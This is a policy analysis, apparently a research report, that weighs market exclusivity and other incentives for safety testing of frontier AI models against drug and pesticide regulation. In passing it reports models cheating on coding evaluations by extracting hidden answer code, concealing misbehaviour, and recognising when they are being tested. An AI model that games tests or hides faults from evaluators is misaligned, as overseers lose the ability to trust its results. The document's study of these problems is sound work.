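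*Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) describes what the FDA can observe before it approves a drug. The agency knows which molecule a firm is testing and which firm is responsible. It knows when trials take place, because firms must register a drug before studying it in people, and it sees the results at about the same time as the firm does. Doctors also know most of the ways a drug can do harm, such as damaging the liver, and can count the cases.

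An AI regulator would start with much less. A developer can run an evaluation on its own computers without telling anyone, repeat it with different settings and submit the run that looks best. In *Certified Safe*, Salvador (2024) proposes approving frontier models much as the US approves aircraft designs, and warns that a developer might falsify its results or release a different model from the one the regulator approved. A reward for testing would give developers more reason to do either.

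Outsiders can't easily check how thoroughly a developer has tested a closed model, because they need the developer's permission to examine it before release. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists 15 evaluation reports in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Developers took part in 12 of them. The other three covered Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, whose weights anyone can download.

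### How long outside testers get

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4 but only days with a later model, o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* links the change to OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and xAI.

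For five other models released in 2025 and 2026, outside testers had between about one and four weeks for testing. miclchen collected the dates for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* from developers' and testers' own reports.

| Model | Outside tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week for most of the work |
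| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Four weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | The UK government's AI Security Institute | Seven days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | Eight days |

A shorter test isn't always worse, since a group that has already built its tests can rerun them quickly. It is also hard to tell from the dates what the testers examined. In its four weeks with GPT-5, METR did not assess whether the model would pursue goals its developer had not intended, or whether people could misuse it to make weapons. SecureBio spent all of its eight days on biology. A regulator that granted exclusivity in proportion to days of testing would give METR's client more than three times as much as SecureBio's, though the two tests covered different subjects.

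METR gave OpenAI its preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before the release. If METR had found a serious problem, OpenAI would have had less than a week to fix it or postpone the launch. Developers sometimes postpone a launch without being promised anything in return, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April 2026.

### What a finished test can show

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR's best-known test gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day. METR then estimates the length of task the model can complete half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating, which included extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

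METR (2026) estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) when cheating counted as failure, which is METR's normal method. The estimate rose to 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours) when METR excluded the cheating attempts, and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's most serious danger level for AI that improves itself, but it based this judgment on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the general trend in AI abilities.

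Some tests have become too easy to be informative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of how well a model works by itself. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion about the model's research abilities mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model can often distinguish evaluations from real use, even when it does not say so. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour after release.

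For this reason METR found the visible faults of GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour in ways people could catch, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that it had learned to hide them. METR adds that ordinary tests before release cannot settle whether it had, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. If a regulator rewarded developers for clean results, it could end up rewarding those whose models hide faults better.

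Testers are not always free to publish what they find, either. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and the review changed none of METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Readers therefore can't tell from the published reports alone how many unfavourable findings a developer has kept back, though the agreement isn't evidence that OpenAI suppressed any.

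Government testing has been no more open. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026 (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026), but had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

### Four ways to measure effort

A law could tie exclusivity to the days a developer spends testing, the tests it completes, the risks it covers or the hazards it finds.

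| What earns exclusivity | What the regulator must observe | Easiest way to earn more |
|---|---|---|
| Days spent | When testing starts and stops | Work slowly |
| Tests completed | Which tests the developer ran | Run easy tests |
| Listed risks covered | Whether each risk got a serious test | Train the model to pass the listed tests |
| Hazards found | Whether each hazard is real and important | Report trivial or repeated faults |

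Basing the length of exclusivity on days of testing would reward slower testing, because the time an AI test takes depends on how many computers the developer uses. An evaluation that needs 1,000 hours of computing can take six weeks on one machine or an hour on 1,000. Days are still the easiest to count and the closest to patent term extension.

Whether a developer profits from idling depends on how many days of exclusivity it gets for each day of testing. Suppose a model would earn $1 billion over a year, or $2.7 million a day, and exclusivity is strong enough to keep profits level. With one day of exclusivity per day of testing and a discount rate of 10 percent, the developer recovers 90 percent of each lost day's profit and has no reason to idle. With one and a half days, it gains about $1 million for every day it does nothing. Where profits fall quickly, the regulator would need to grant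 many more days of exclusivity per day of testing to repay honest developers, and the right number would differ from model to model.

Rewarding developers for each test has the opposite fault, because it encourages speed and quantity. A developer could run hundreds of tests on which its model already scores near the maximum. The regulator would also have to decide what counts as one test. METR's 100 coding tasks could be one test or 100. The assessment behind METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) could not sensibly be rewarded by the test. It drew on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own systems to working out how to mimic sunlight. It also drew on information about how companies use AI internally, and on the absence of evidence that METR would have expected to see.

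Rewarding coverage is better, because the regulator decides which dangers matter. It could list them, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and grant exclusivity only for a serious test of each, much as the FDA's written requests specify the trials it wants in children. But a developer that knows the tests can train its model on similar questions until it passes, without making it safer in other situations. The regulator could keep some tests secret, and Salvador recommends that it build a private collection.

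A list also leaves out any failure its writers did not imagine. Carpenter notes that medicine took a century or more to learn what can go wrong with most drugs, and warns against assuming that the worst harm so far is the worst possible. Carpenter suggests that experts, with help from AI models, invent detailed accounts of failures that have not happened yet. Salvador proposes that the regulator write new requirements for each model during its training. Both ideas would improve coverage, but they would make it harder for a developer to predict what its testing would earn.

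Paying developers for the hazards they find could reward carelessness, even though it seems the most direct way to reward a thorough search, because a developer that built its model carelessly would have more to find than one that built a safe model from the start. A developer could also report one weakness as ten by describing ten slightly different questions that expose it.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled a related problem in *Both Eyes Open*. In their model, the government licenses private regulators to inspect AI companies, and each regulator decides whether to pay for good detection methods. The companies see this choice before deciding how safely to work. If the government pays regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, good regulators lose their income, because companies facing them behave well and leave nothing to catch. Regulators then stop investing in detection,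 and companies become careless again. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators every time, except when they miss something they should have caught.

The equivalent for developers would be exclusivity that they lose if someone later finds a serious hazard that good testing would have revealed. Suppose careful testing costs $10 million more than careless testing and cuts the chance of releasing such a hazard from 20 percent to 5 percent. If someone always finds the hazard in time, careful testing raises the developer's chance of keeping the reward by 15 percentage points, so the reward must be worth at least $67 million to cover the extra cost. If half the hazards stay hidden for the model's whole commercial life, the reward must be worth at least $133 million. In the earlier illustration where profits halved every six months, 45 extra days were worth only $47 million.

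### Approval is already a reward

Most drug firms care more about approval than about extra protection, because they can't sell a drug without approval. Carpenter argues that a regulator that can refuse a product usually sets a higher standard than the firm would, so firms run more experiments. Salvador thinks this could work for AI even under a weak approval rule, where the regulator takes a developer's records on trust, because a fuller record might make approval quicker or more certain.

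An invented example shows how little exclusivity might add. A model would earn $1 billion, spread evenly over its year on the market. Careful testing would cost $20 million and delay the launch by two weeks, losing another $38 million in earnings, but would raise the chance of approval from 80 to 95 percent. If the developer could never sell a rejected model, careful testing would increase its expected profit by about $94 million, so it would test carefully even without exclusivity. Exclusivity worth $47 million would add only about $7 million to that incentive, because careful testing would raise the chance of receiving it by 15 percentage points. The developer would have a 95 percent chance of collecting the full $47 million, mostly for work it would have done anyway.

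Rejection might instead mean only a delay, with the developer fixing its model and launching 60 days later. Careful testing would then leave the developer about $33 million worse off than careless testing, so it would test carelessly and risk rejection. The regulator could make careful testing worthwhile by offering exclusivity worth about $220 million for passing at the first attempt, or by making rejected developers wait about 140 days instead of 60. The longer wait would affect customers only if a model failed.

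Both methods depend on the regulator being able to tell careful testing from careless testing. If it can't, careful testing won't improve the chance of approval, so exclusivity that comes with approval won't encourage it. Carpenter doubts that a simple copy of the FDA's system would suit frontier AI, partly for this reason. But he also notes that drug firms have good reason to behave well with the FDA because their future profits depend on its later decisions. That incentive should carry over well to AI, since developers that release a flagship model every two or three months would return to their regulator much sooner than drug firms do.

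Approval rules delay releases. Salvador writes that no lead in frontier AI lasts longer than a year, so developers might be able to tolerate only a short delay. This is a reason to keep reviews short, but not to grant exclusivity, which mostly can't make up for the delay.

### The race to pass first

If only the first model to pass its tests wins exclusivity, developers have a new reason to hurry. Suppose two developers have equally good models, each of which would earn $500 million after paying for quick testing. Thorough testing costs $30 million more. Quick testing is enough to pass, but it exposes the developer to an expected $40 million in losses from later incidents. Without exclusivity, each developer earns $470 million by testing thoroughly and $460 million by testing quickly, so both test thoroughly.

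Now suppose the law lets the first developer to pass testing keep the other out of the market for a while, which moves $100 million from the slower developer to the faster one. If they finish together, each has an even chance of winning exclusivity. The table gives their expected profits in millions of dollars.

| | B tests thoroughly | B tests quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests thoroughly** | A 470, B 470 | A 370, B 560 |
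| **A tests quickly** | A 560, B 370 | A 460, B 460 |

Each company now earns more by testing quickly, whatever the other does. Each ends up with $460 million, less than it earned before the law offered a reward, and the public gets two poorly tested models. With these numbers, any prize above $10 million has the same effect.

The example leaves out the ordinary advantages of launching first. If the Financial Times' sources are right, these already push developers to cut testing short. Exclusivity would add to that pressure. In Bova and colleagues' model, too, a company that skips safety work moves faster and usually takes the whole market. Even leading developers seem to find it hard to slow down alone. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how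 AI is accelerating its own work*.

A regulator could stop the race by refusing to approve any model that has had only quick tests. But if the regulator can recognise a quick test, the approval rule is enough to make developers test thoroughly, even without exclusivity.

Alternatively, the law could give the same reward to every developer that passes. If each received $50 million, both would go back to thorough testing, since finishing first would no longer matter. But they would have no more reason to be careful than before the law unless quick testing made them more likely to lose the reward. If quick testing carried a 30 percent chance of losing the $50 million, thorough testing would be worth another $15 million to each developer.

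It is hard to see what form this shared reward could take. Two developers can't each have the right to keep the other off the market. The law could protect both from companies that haven't passed the tests, but where testing is mandatory those companies can't sell their models anyway. It could also shut out companies that pass later, which would protect the existing leaders from new competitors. Of the four designs considered earlier, the right to stop others from training on a model's outputs fits best, because any number of developers can hold it at once, but it is one of the weaker rewards.

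### Several rewards for one model

Developers rarely release just one version of a model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three versions: a flagship called Sol, a cheaper model called Terra, and a still faster and cheaper one called Luna. It assessed all three together and published one safety report. If each version had earned its own exclusivity, OpenAI would have had reason to separate them.

Suppose testing a family of models costs $30 million for the first version and $3 million for each of the others, because most of the work carries over. If each version earns exclusivity worth $20 million, a developer with one version loses $10 million and a developer with three gains $24 million. The developer with three versions could also keep rivals out for 135 days by releasing them 45 days apart, each with 45 days of protection.

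Drug law limits this by tying most extensions to the active ingredient, but an AI model has no component that stable. Carpenter expects defining the product to be one of the hardest problems for any approval rule. Too wide a definition would make the regulator examine so many models that it would miss dangers in some of them, while too narrow a definition would let some dangerous models escape testing. People can alter a model cheaply by training a small addition to it, and models may increasingly help to build other models.

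Lawmakers could grant one reward per training run, but a developer could then earn another by making a slightly different model with a short extra run. Lawmakers could instead set a minimum amount of computing power for a model to qualify. Salvador cites a forecast that training a model with the abilities implied by one such threshold would cost $1 million by 2028, down from over $150 million in 2024. A fixed threshold would soon cover many small developers or miss capable models that need less computing power.

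The simplest rule would allow each developer one reward a year. That would stop the splitting, but the developer would claim the reward for its best-selling model and have no extra reason to test the others well. The regulator also should not discourage tests on several versions of a model. METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol in its final form and with safeguards removed. Comparing the two can show how much of a model's safety depends on safeguards that someone might get around.

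### Paying for openness

The best argument for exclusivity is that it would compensate a developer that chooses to test for longer than its rivals. If profits halve every six months, four more weeks of testing cost the developer about 13 percent of its first year's profit, while less careful rivals take its customers. Exclusivity would return some of that money without public spending, which matters because AI regulators have tended to have little money. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues note in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025) that the US government's AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI, had a budget of $10 million in 2024, the year Anthropic received a $4 billion investment from Amazon alone.

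Customers would still pay for the reward, but the government could get something valuable in return by granting exclusivity only to developers that publish their full test results, including the bad ones, and that give up the right to block an outside tester's conclusions. A regulator can check both conditions, which it can't do for the quality of a search for hazards.

Developers could give evaluators much better access than they usually do. Third-party evaluators have mostly tested models from the outside before release, according to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The paper recommends giving them access similar to an employee's, including to staff, documents and internal systems, and having them publish detailed reports at least every three months. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already allowed something closer to this, giving METR access to their most capable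 internal models in a pilot from February to March 2026, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes.

The pilot also weakens the case for exclusivity, because the four companies took part without it. Offering exclusivity might persuade others to take part, or persuade the same four to be more open. But a developer with something to hide could decline the offer, as with Morten's disclosure plan for drugs.

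### Harms that appear after release

Some dangers become apparent only when millions of people use a model, however openly its developer tests it. Gailmard and colleagues argue that many risks depend on where and how people use a model, and that companies adapting a model can accidentally weaken its safeguards. Exclusivity granted for tests before release does not encourage anyone to look for these harms.

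Lawmakers could hold back part of the reward until a developer had studied its model in use. Drug firms have a poor record of finishing such studies. Carpenter cites research on drugs approved in 2008, which found that after five years firms had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to study them further. For drugs approved between 2013 and 2016, more than seven in ten commitments and reports were late by the end of 2020. An AI model would be long out of date after five years, so the studies would have to finish within months.

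Putting the protection at the end of the model's first year would let the regulator withdraw it if a serious fault came to light. But in the six-month illustration the developer would lose at most $47 million, and it might earn more than that by keeping quiet about the fault and continuing to sell the model. Salvador notes that AI developers may gain from leaving an unsafe model on the market.

A threat to take exclusivity away could make developers hide problems. Users and outside researchers will find some faults, but the developer sees far more of how people use its model. If it would lose exclusivity by reporting a fault, it has a reason not to look for faults. Gailmard and colleagues stress that a reporting system must give companies a reason to take part. They recommend requiring reports only for a narrow group of severe incidents and keeping the rest voluntary, because broader requirements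 tend to discourage reporting or produce many poor reports.

A developer could therefore be allowed to keep its exclusivity if it promptly reported and fixed a serious fault, and lose it only for concealing one. That would remove the reason to stay silent, but a developer whose careless testing missed the fault could then keep the exclusivity meant to reward testing.

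## Other ways to pay for testing or enforce it

Governments can get products tested in several other ways, most of which don't keep competitors out of the market. The options differ in whether a developer earns more by testing more, who pays, whom they exclude, and how firms can game them.

| Method | Does extra testing earn more? | Who pays | Whom it excludes | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
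| Exclusivity | Only if its length depends on testing | Customers | Rivals | Test slowly or split the product |
| Public funding | Yes, the government buys each test | Taxpayers | Nobody | Give testers limited access |
| Tax credit | Yes, in proportion to spending | Taxpayers | Nobody | Relabel ordinary development as testing |
| Review deadline funded by fees | No, but it shortens the wait | Developers | Firms that can't afford the fee | Send evidence late |
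| Voucher for faster review | No, each approval earns one voucher | Voucher buyers and others in the queue | Nobody | Earn it with an old or easy product |
| Sharing test costs | Partly | Later entrants | Firms that won't pay | Inflate the bill |
| Protection from lawsuits | Only up to the certifier's standard | People the product harms | Nobody | Pick a lenient certifier |
| Purchasing condition | Only up to the buyer's standard | Government buyers | Untested models, from public contracts | Test a special version |
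| Enforced mandate | Only up to the legal standard | Developers and waiting customers | Models that fail | Do the minimum |

### Public money and tax credits

The government can run tests itself or pay someone else to run them, as Congress has done for children's medicines. Six more months of exclusivity are worth nothing on a drug that already has generic competitors, so a 2002 law provided for the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, to pay for children's trials of such drugs. One of these trials, which firms had little reason to fund, compared two old drugs for prolonged seizures in 273 children and found that they worked about equally well.

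Public funding can cost far less than exclusivity. *Six-Month Market Exclusivity Extensions To Promote Research Offer Substantial Returns* (2017) examined 13 drugs that won approval for an additional, rare disease between 2005 and 2010. The trials cost an estimated median of $29.8 million per drug. A proposed reward of six more months of exclusivity for such approvals would have earned the manufacturer a median of $94.6 million.

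This comparison makes public funding look cheaper than it would be, because all 13 drugs succeeded. A government that funded trials would also pay for the failures. If one project in three succeeded, each success would cost about $89 million, and most of the saving would disappear.

If the government paid for AI testing, it would be buying information about a model that already exists, so a bad result would not waste the money. Suppose four developers each release five flagship models a year and a full evaluation costs $20 million per model. Testing them all would cost $400 million a year, or 40 times the 2024 budget of the US AI Safety Institute.

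Existing law allows a smaller, voluntary version, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026). Developers would give CAISI access to models with new capabilities, and the federal cybersecurity agency would fund precautions by governments and companies that the models might put at risk. Exclusivity would not pay for these precautions, because the money goes to the developer. The foundation expects developers to take part because it would help them avoid a public backlash and perhaps stricter rules.

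Public money can pay for tests, but it doesn't replace the profit a developer loses by delaying release. The hypothetical developer would bear $50 million of the harm from an untested model, while testing would cost it $20 million and another $100 million in lost profit. Even if the government paid the whole $20 million, testing would mean giving up $100 million to avoid a $50 million loss, so the developer would skip the tests. Grants would change its decision only if the tests caused little delay or the law required them anyway. The government would also need good access to the model, because a developer that didn't want bad news could give testers little time or a restricted version.

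A tax credit refunds part of what a firm spends. The US has one for clinical trials of rare-disease drugs. It covered half the cost until a 2017 law cut it to a quarter. A firm gets money back on each extra dollar it spends on testing, but it can't profit by wasting money because it still pays the rest. But a quarter of $20 million is $5 million, far too little to change the developer's decision.

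Tax credits are also easier to abuse in AI than in medicine. A clinical trial is a distinct event with a registered plan, but a test of how well a model writes code can serve both as product development and as a check for dangerous hacking skills. A developer could claim the credit for work it needed to do to sell the model, and tax officials would struggle to tell the difference. A start-up without profits would get nothing unless the government paid the credit in cash.

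### Deadlines that fees pay for

A regulator can also reduce what firms lose by waiting if it reviews their products faster. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug firms for reviews and use the money to hire more staff. In return, the agency committed to deadlines. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* gives the targets as ten months for 90 percent of new drugs and six months for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

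Those 14 months came at the start of a drug's sales, when they are worth most to the firm. Suppose a patent had 12 years left when the faster review ended, and sales were constant. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a firm that had waited the extra 14 months would need about four and a half more years of protection to make up for the delay. Faster review also gets the drug to patients sooner, whereas longer protection makes them pay more.

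Reviewers facing a deadline might approve a product because time is running out. In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that the FDA's drug approvals bunched in the weeks before its deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later getting the agency's strongest warning, compared with drugs approved at other times.

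Withdrawals are rare, so the first estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. Difficult drugs might also take longer to review and so end up near the deadline, but that can't easily explain the whole pattern. The most difficult drugs should often run past the deadline, and the comparison group included drugs that did. FDA staff disputed the data, and Carpenter and the other researchers defended their conclusion. The finding doesn't show that deadlines did more harm than good, because it doesn't count patients who benefited from faster approvals.

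A faster review could be worth more to developers than exclusivity. In the earlier illustration, a model made $1 billion in profit over a year, with profits halving every six months. If its rivals weren't waiting, cutting its delay from 45 days to 30 would be worth about $66 million, compared with $47 million for 45 days of protection at the end of the year. A $20 million fee for the faster review would take 2 percent of the model's profit and could also pay for the evaluation.

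The drug evidence suggests some precautions. The review period should start only when testers have all the access they need, or a developer could withhold evidence until testers had no time to examine it. If the regulator missed its deadline, it could refund the fee instead of approving the model automatically. It would also need some independence from the few companies paying for its staff. None of this rewards better testing, but a developer that expects a quick review has less reason to cut its own tests short.

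### Vouchers for faster review

Congress has also rewarded drug firms with faster reviews. Since 2007, a firm that wins approval for a drug against a neglected tropical disease has been able to receive a priority review voucher, which lets it have a different drug reviewed in about six months instead of ten. The firm can use the voucher on a likely best-seller or sell it. Congress later extended the programme to drugs for rare diseases in children and for threats such as anthrax.

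By 2019 the FDA had awarded 31 vouchers, and firms had sold 17 of them for about $67 million to $350 million each, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. The office found few studies of whether vouchers changed research, and those studies reported little or no effect. All seven companies it interviewed said vouchers had influenced their decisions, but companies that benefit from the programme have an incentive to say this.

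In a 2019 *Health Affairs* paper, Thomas Hwang and three co-authors studied drugs for rare childhood diseases. They found no change in the rate at which new drugs entered clinical trials after the vouchers began, but drugs already in trials were more likely to move from phase 1 to phase 2. The antibiotic law also did more for existing projects than for new ones.

Firms have also earned vouchers for old drugs. Knight Therapeutics received one in 2014 for miltefosine, which doctors in India had used for more than a decade to treat a parasitic disease. Knight sold the voucher to Gilead for $125 million. American patients gained an approved drug, but the voucher paid for little new research. Congress later required new clinical studies for tropical disease vouchers.

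In June 2025 the FDA announced a different kind of voucher, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which promises a review in one to two months and can't be sold. The agency gives these vouchers to companies whose products serve national priorities, including drug manufacturing in the United States and lower prices. A firm can therefore qualify without doing any extra testing, and officials have wide discretion over who gets one. The programme is too new for good evidence on whether it changes research, and reviews this fast renew the concern about rushed approvals.

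For an AI developer, a voucher would have a clear advantage over exclusivity because the benefit would come at launch, before the model goes out of date. But a voucher would be valuable only if ordinary reviews were slow, so the regulator would have a reason to leave the queue long. If the regulator had a fixed number of testers, other developers would wait longer each time someone used a voucher. A developer could also earn a voucher by thoroughly testing a small, safe model, then use it to get a faster review of its most dangerous one.

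### Making later entrants share the cost

Pesticide makers get no patent extension for the time they lose to required tests, but US law lets them recover some of the cost from competitors. *FIFRA—Chemical Testing Issues* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2005) explains that the first applicant must test a pesticide's chemistry before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) will register it. The agency uses the results to judge whether the product poses an unreasonable risk. Under the 1947 version of the law, officials could use one firm's results to judge a competitor's product without any payment to the first firm.

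Under the present system, the first firm to register a new active ingredient has exclusive use of its data for ten years after registration, according to the text published by GovInfo. During those years, a rival needs the firm's permission to rely on the data. After that, a rival can use the data without permission but must offer to pay for it until 15 years after the first firm submitted it, according to EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual Chapter 10* (2021).

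Suppose a firm submits its tests in 2000 and registers the pesticide in 2002. Rivals need the firm's permission to use the data until 2012, must pay for it from 2012 to 2015, and can use it free after that. A rival that runs its own tests can apply at any time, though patents may still stop it.

The firms negotiate the price themselves. If they can't agree, either can start binding arbitration. The federal trial court in New York described this procedure in *Union Carbide Agr. Products Co. v. Ruckleshaus* (1983). The Supreme Court upheld the arbitration system in 1985, and the court in *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C* (2002) confirmed that a firm can sue to enforce an award.

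The statute doesn't specify how arbitrators should calculate the price. They might divide the cost of the tests equally or charge the newcomer for the value of entering the market sooner. If the tests cost $10 million and let one newcomer earn an extra $30 million, the original firm would get $5 million under the first method and could get much more under the second. Taft's *Think Before You Cite* warns that a newcomer may decide to rely on the data without knowing how much it will owe.

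Splitting testing costs is harder to game than exclusivity. If one rival shares the costs, the original firm gets back 50 cents of each extra dollar it spends on tests, so it loses money by running useless ones. It might still exaggerate its costs, but arbitrators can check them against invoices. However, the firm recovers nothing if no rival appears, and the payment doesn't cover sales it lost while testing.

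Pesticide law also uses exclusivity to encourage extra tests. For every three "minor uses" a firm adds to a pesticide's registration, it earns one more year of exclusive use, up to three extra years. Minor uses include treatments for crops grown on little land. The firm must request the extension from EPA and show that it qualifies. Because the reward grows with the number of uses, it is closer to payment by results than the fixed six months of exclusivity given for a set of children's drug trials. But the extension is still worth most for pesticides with large sales, whatever the extra tests cost.

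AI developers could share some of their test results this way. Companies that adapt an open-weight model could pay its original developer to use the results, and test only their own changes. The prices would have to be set in advance, because arbitration could easily last longer than the model's year on the market.

Results carry over poorly between independently trained models, but other developers can reuse the tests. Suppose one developer spends $8 million on a secure set of tests for whether a model will help with biological weapons. If three others later use it and the four divide the cost equally, each pays $2 million. The first developer can then afford to build a better test than it would have built alone. A neutral organisation would have to hold the questions, since a developer that could see them could train its model to pass.

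### Protection from lawsuits

Several proposals would reward AI developers with legal protection instead of sales. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who later advised the White House, proposed the best-known version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government body would license private organisations to set safety standards and audit developers every year. Developers that chose to join could not be sued for harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

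Ball's shield wouldn't protect a developer that acted recklessly or deceitfully, or one whose own model escaped during testing and harmed someone. Ball suggests that the shield could also weaken or disappear when harm passed a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. The main argument for the shield is an analogy with phone companies, which don't pay when someone uses their networks to commit fraud. Ball also expects competing private bodies to keep up with the technology better than a government agency would.

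No legislature appears to have enacted the plan. California came close to a broader version with SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the original bill as granting near-total immunity. If a certified model injured someone, neither the developer nor a company using the model would be liable unless the misconduct was intentional.

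The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in a certified self-driving system and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee argued that certified developers would do only what the certifier required, and that certifiers competing for business would be tempted to lower their standards. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier.

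Supporters expected the bill to bring more predictability. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised it as a way to manage risks through voluntary cooperation, without heavy-handed rules. This approach may well have attracted developers worried about lawsuits, but it doesn't address the objection about what they would do once certified.

Suppose tests beyond the certifier's standard would cost a developer $20 million and save it $30 million in expected damages. The developer would run them today, but not if a certificate removed most of its liability. This liability shield would also be worth most to developers whose models were most likely to hurt someone, much as exclusivity is worth most to firms with best-selling drugs.

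McNerney first agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence. Later versions dropped the presumption too, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on September 9, 2026. McNerney's office describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on January 1.

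The final text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor. The state has until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as independent verification organisations. Developers may pay these auditors market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. In a lawsuit, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can therefore use a good audit in its defence, but can still lose if it was careless.

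This is a better bargain than immunity because the audit's value depends on how convincing it is, but it still relies on good auditors. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. It mentions a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' practices much.

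Lawmakers in Washington have been moving towards more liability for AI developers. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would lower the barriers to third-party lawsuits against AI developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes senators of both parties calling for civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Greater liability makes a developer bear more of the harm, which gives it a reason to test beyond a certifier's minimum. Liability works badly for disasters so large that the developer could not pay for the damage.

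A related reward is exemption from state AI laws. The Senate negotiators' September draft would override these laws, according to Stan, though none of the three main bills now before Congress would override stronger state laws. A developer would get the exemption regardless of how well it tested its AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged senators in a joint letter not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards.

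### Conditions on government purchases

A government can refuse to buy models that haven't passed certain tests. This doesn't require a new regulator with power over private sales, but it keeps untested models out of only one part of the market. The California committee thought the trust of customers and public buyers might be enough of a reward for certification, without any immunity.

The size of the incentive depends on how much the government buys. If public contracts brought in 5 percent of a model's $1 billion in profit, the developer would have $50 million at stake. That would cover $20 million of testing, but not if delaying the launch also lost the developer $100 million in profit.

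The developer could avoid delaying its launch by selling to private customers at once and testing the model only before selling it to the government. The public would then get the test results after the model was already in wide use. To encourage earlier testing, the government would have to buy only models that had passed the tests before being released to anyone. It would also have to check that the tests covered the public version, since a developer could prepare a more cautious version for officials.

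Such conditions slow public buyers down and limit their choices. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 892, which would have stopped California agencies from buying automated decision systems until the state had adopted a purchasing standard. In his veto message, he warned of delays and higher costs for important projects. A condition that applied only to new frontier models and used tests the developers already ran would disrupt purchasing less, but it would also add less testing.

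### Enforcement without a reward

A legal duty to test needs no reward if it delays every rival equally. The hypothetical developer stood to lose $100 million by waiting because customers could buy from rivals that hadn't waited. If every rival had to wait too, most of those customers would still be available after the tests, and the loss might fall to $10 million. Testing would then cost the developer $30 million in total, less than the $50 million of harm it would avoid, so it would be willing to test as long as its rivals had to.

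OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have all accepted the White House's December 31 deadline for hiring outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Close competitors may find outside checks easier to accept when their main rivals accept them too. But an agreement is weaker than a law. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signers had already complained in September that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow, and asked Congress to make independent audits mandatory.

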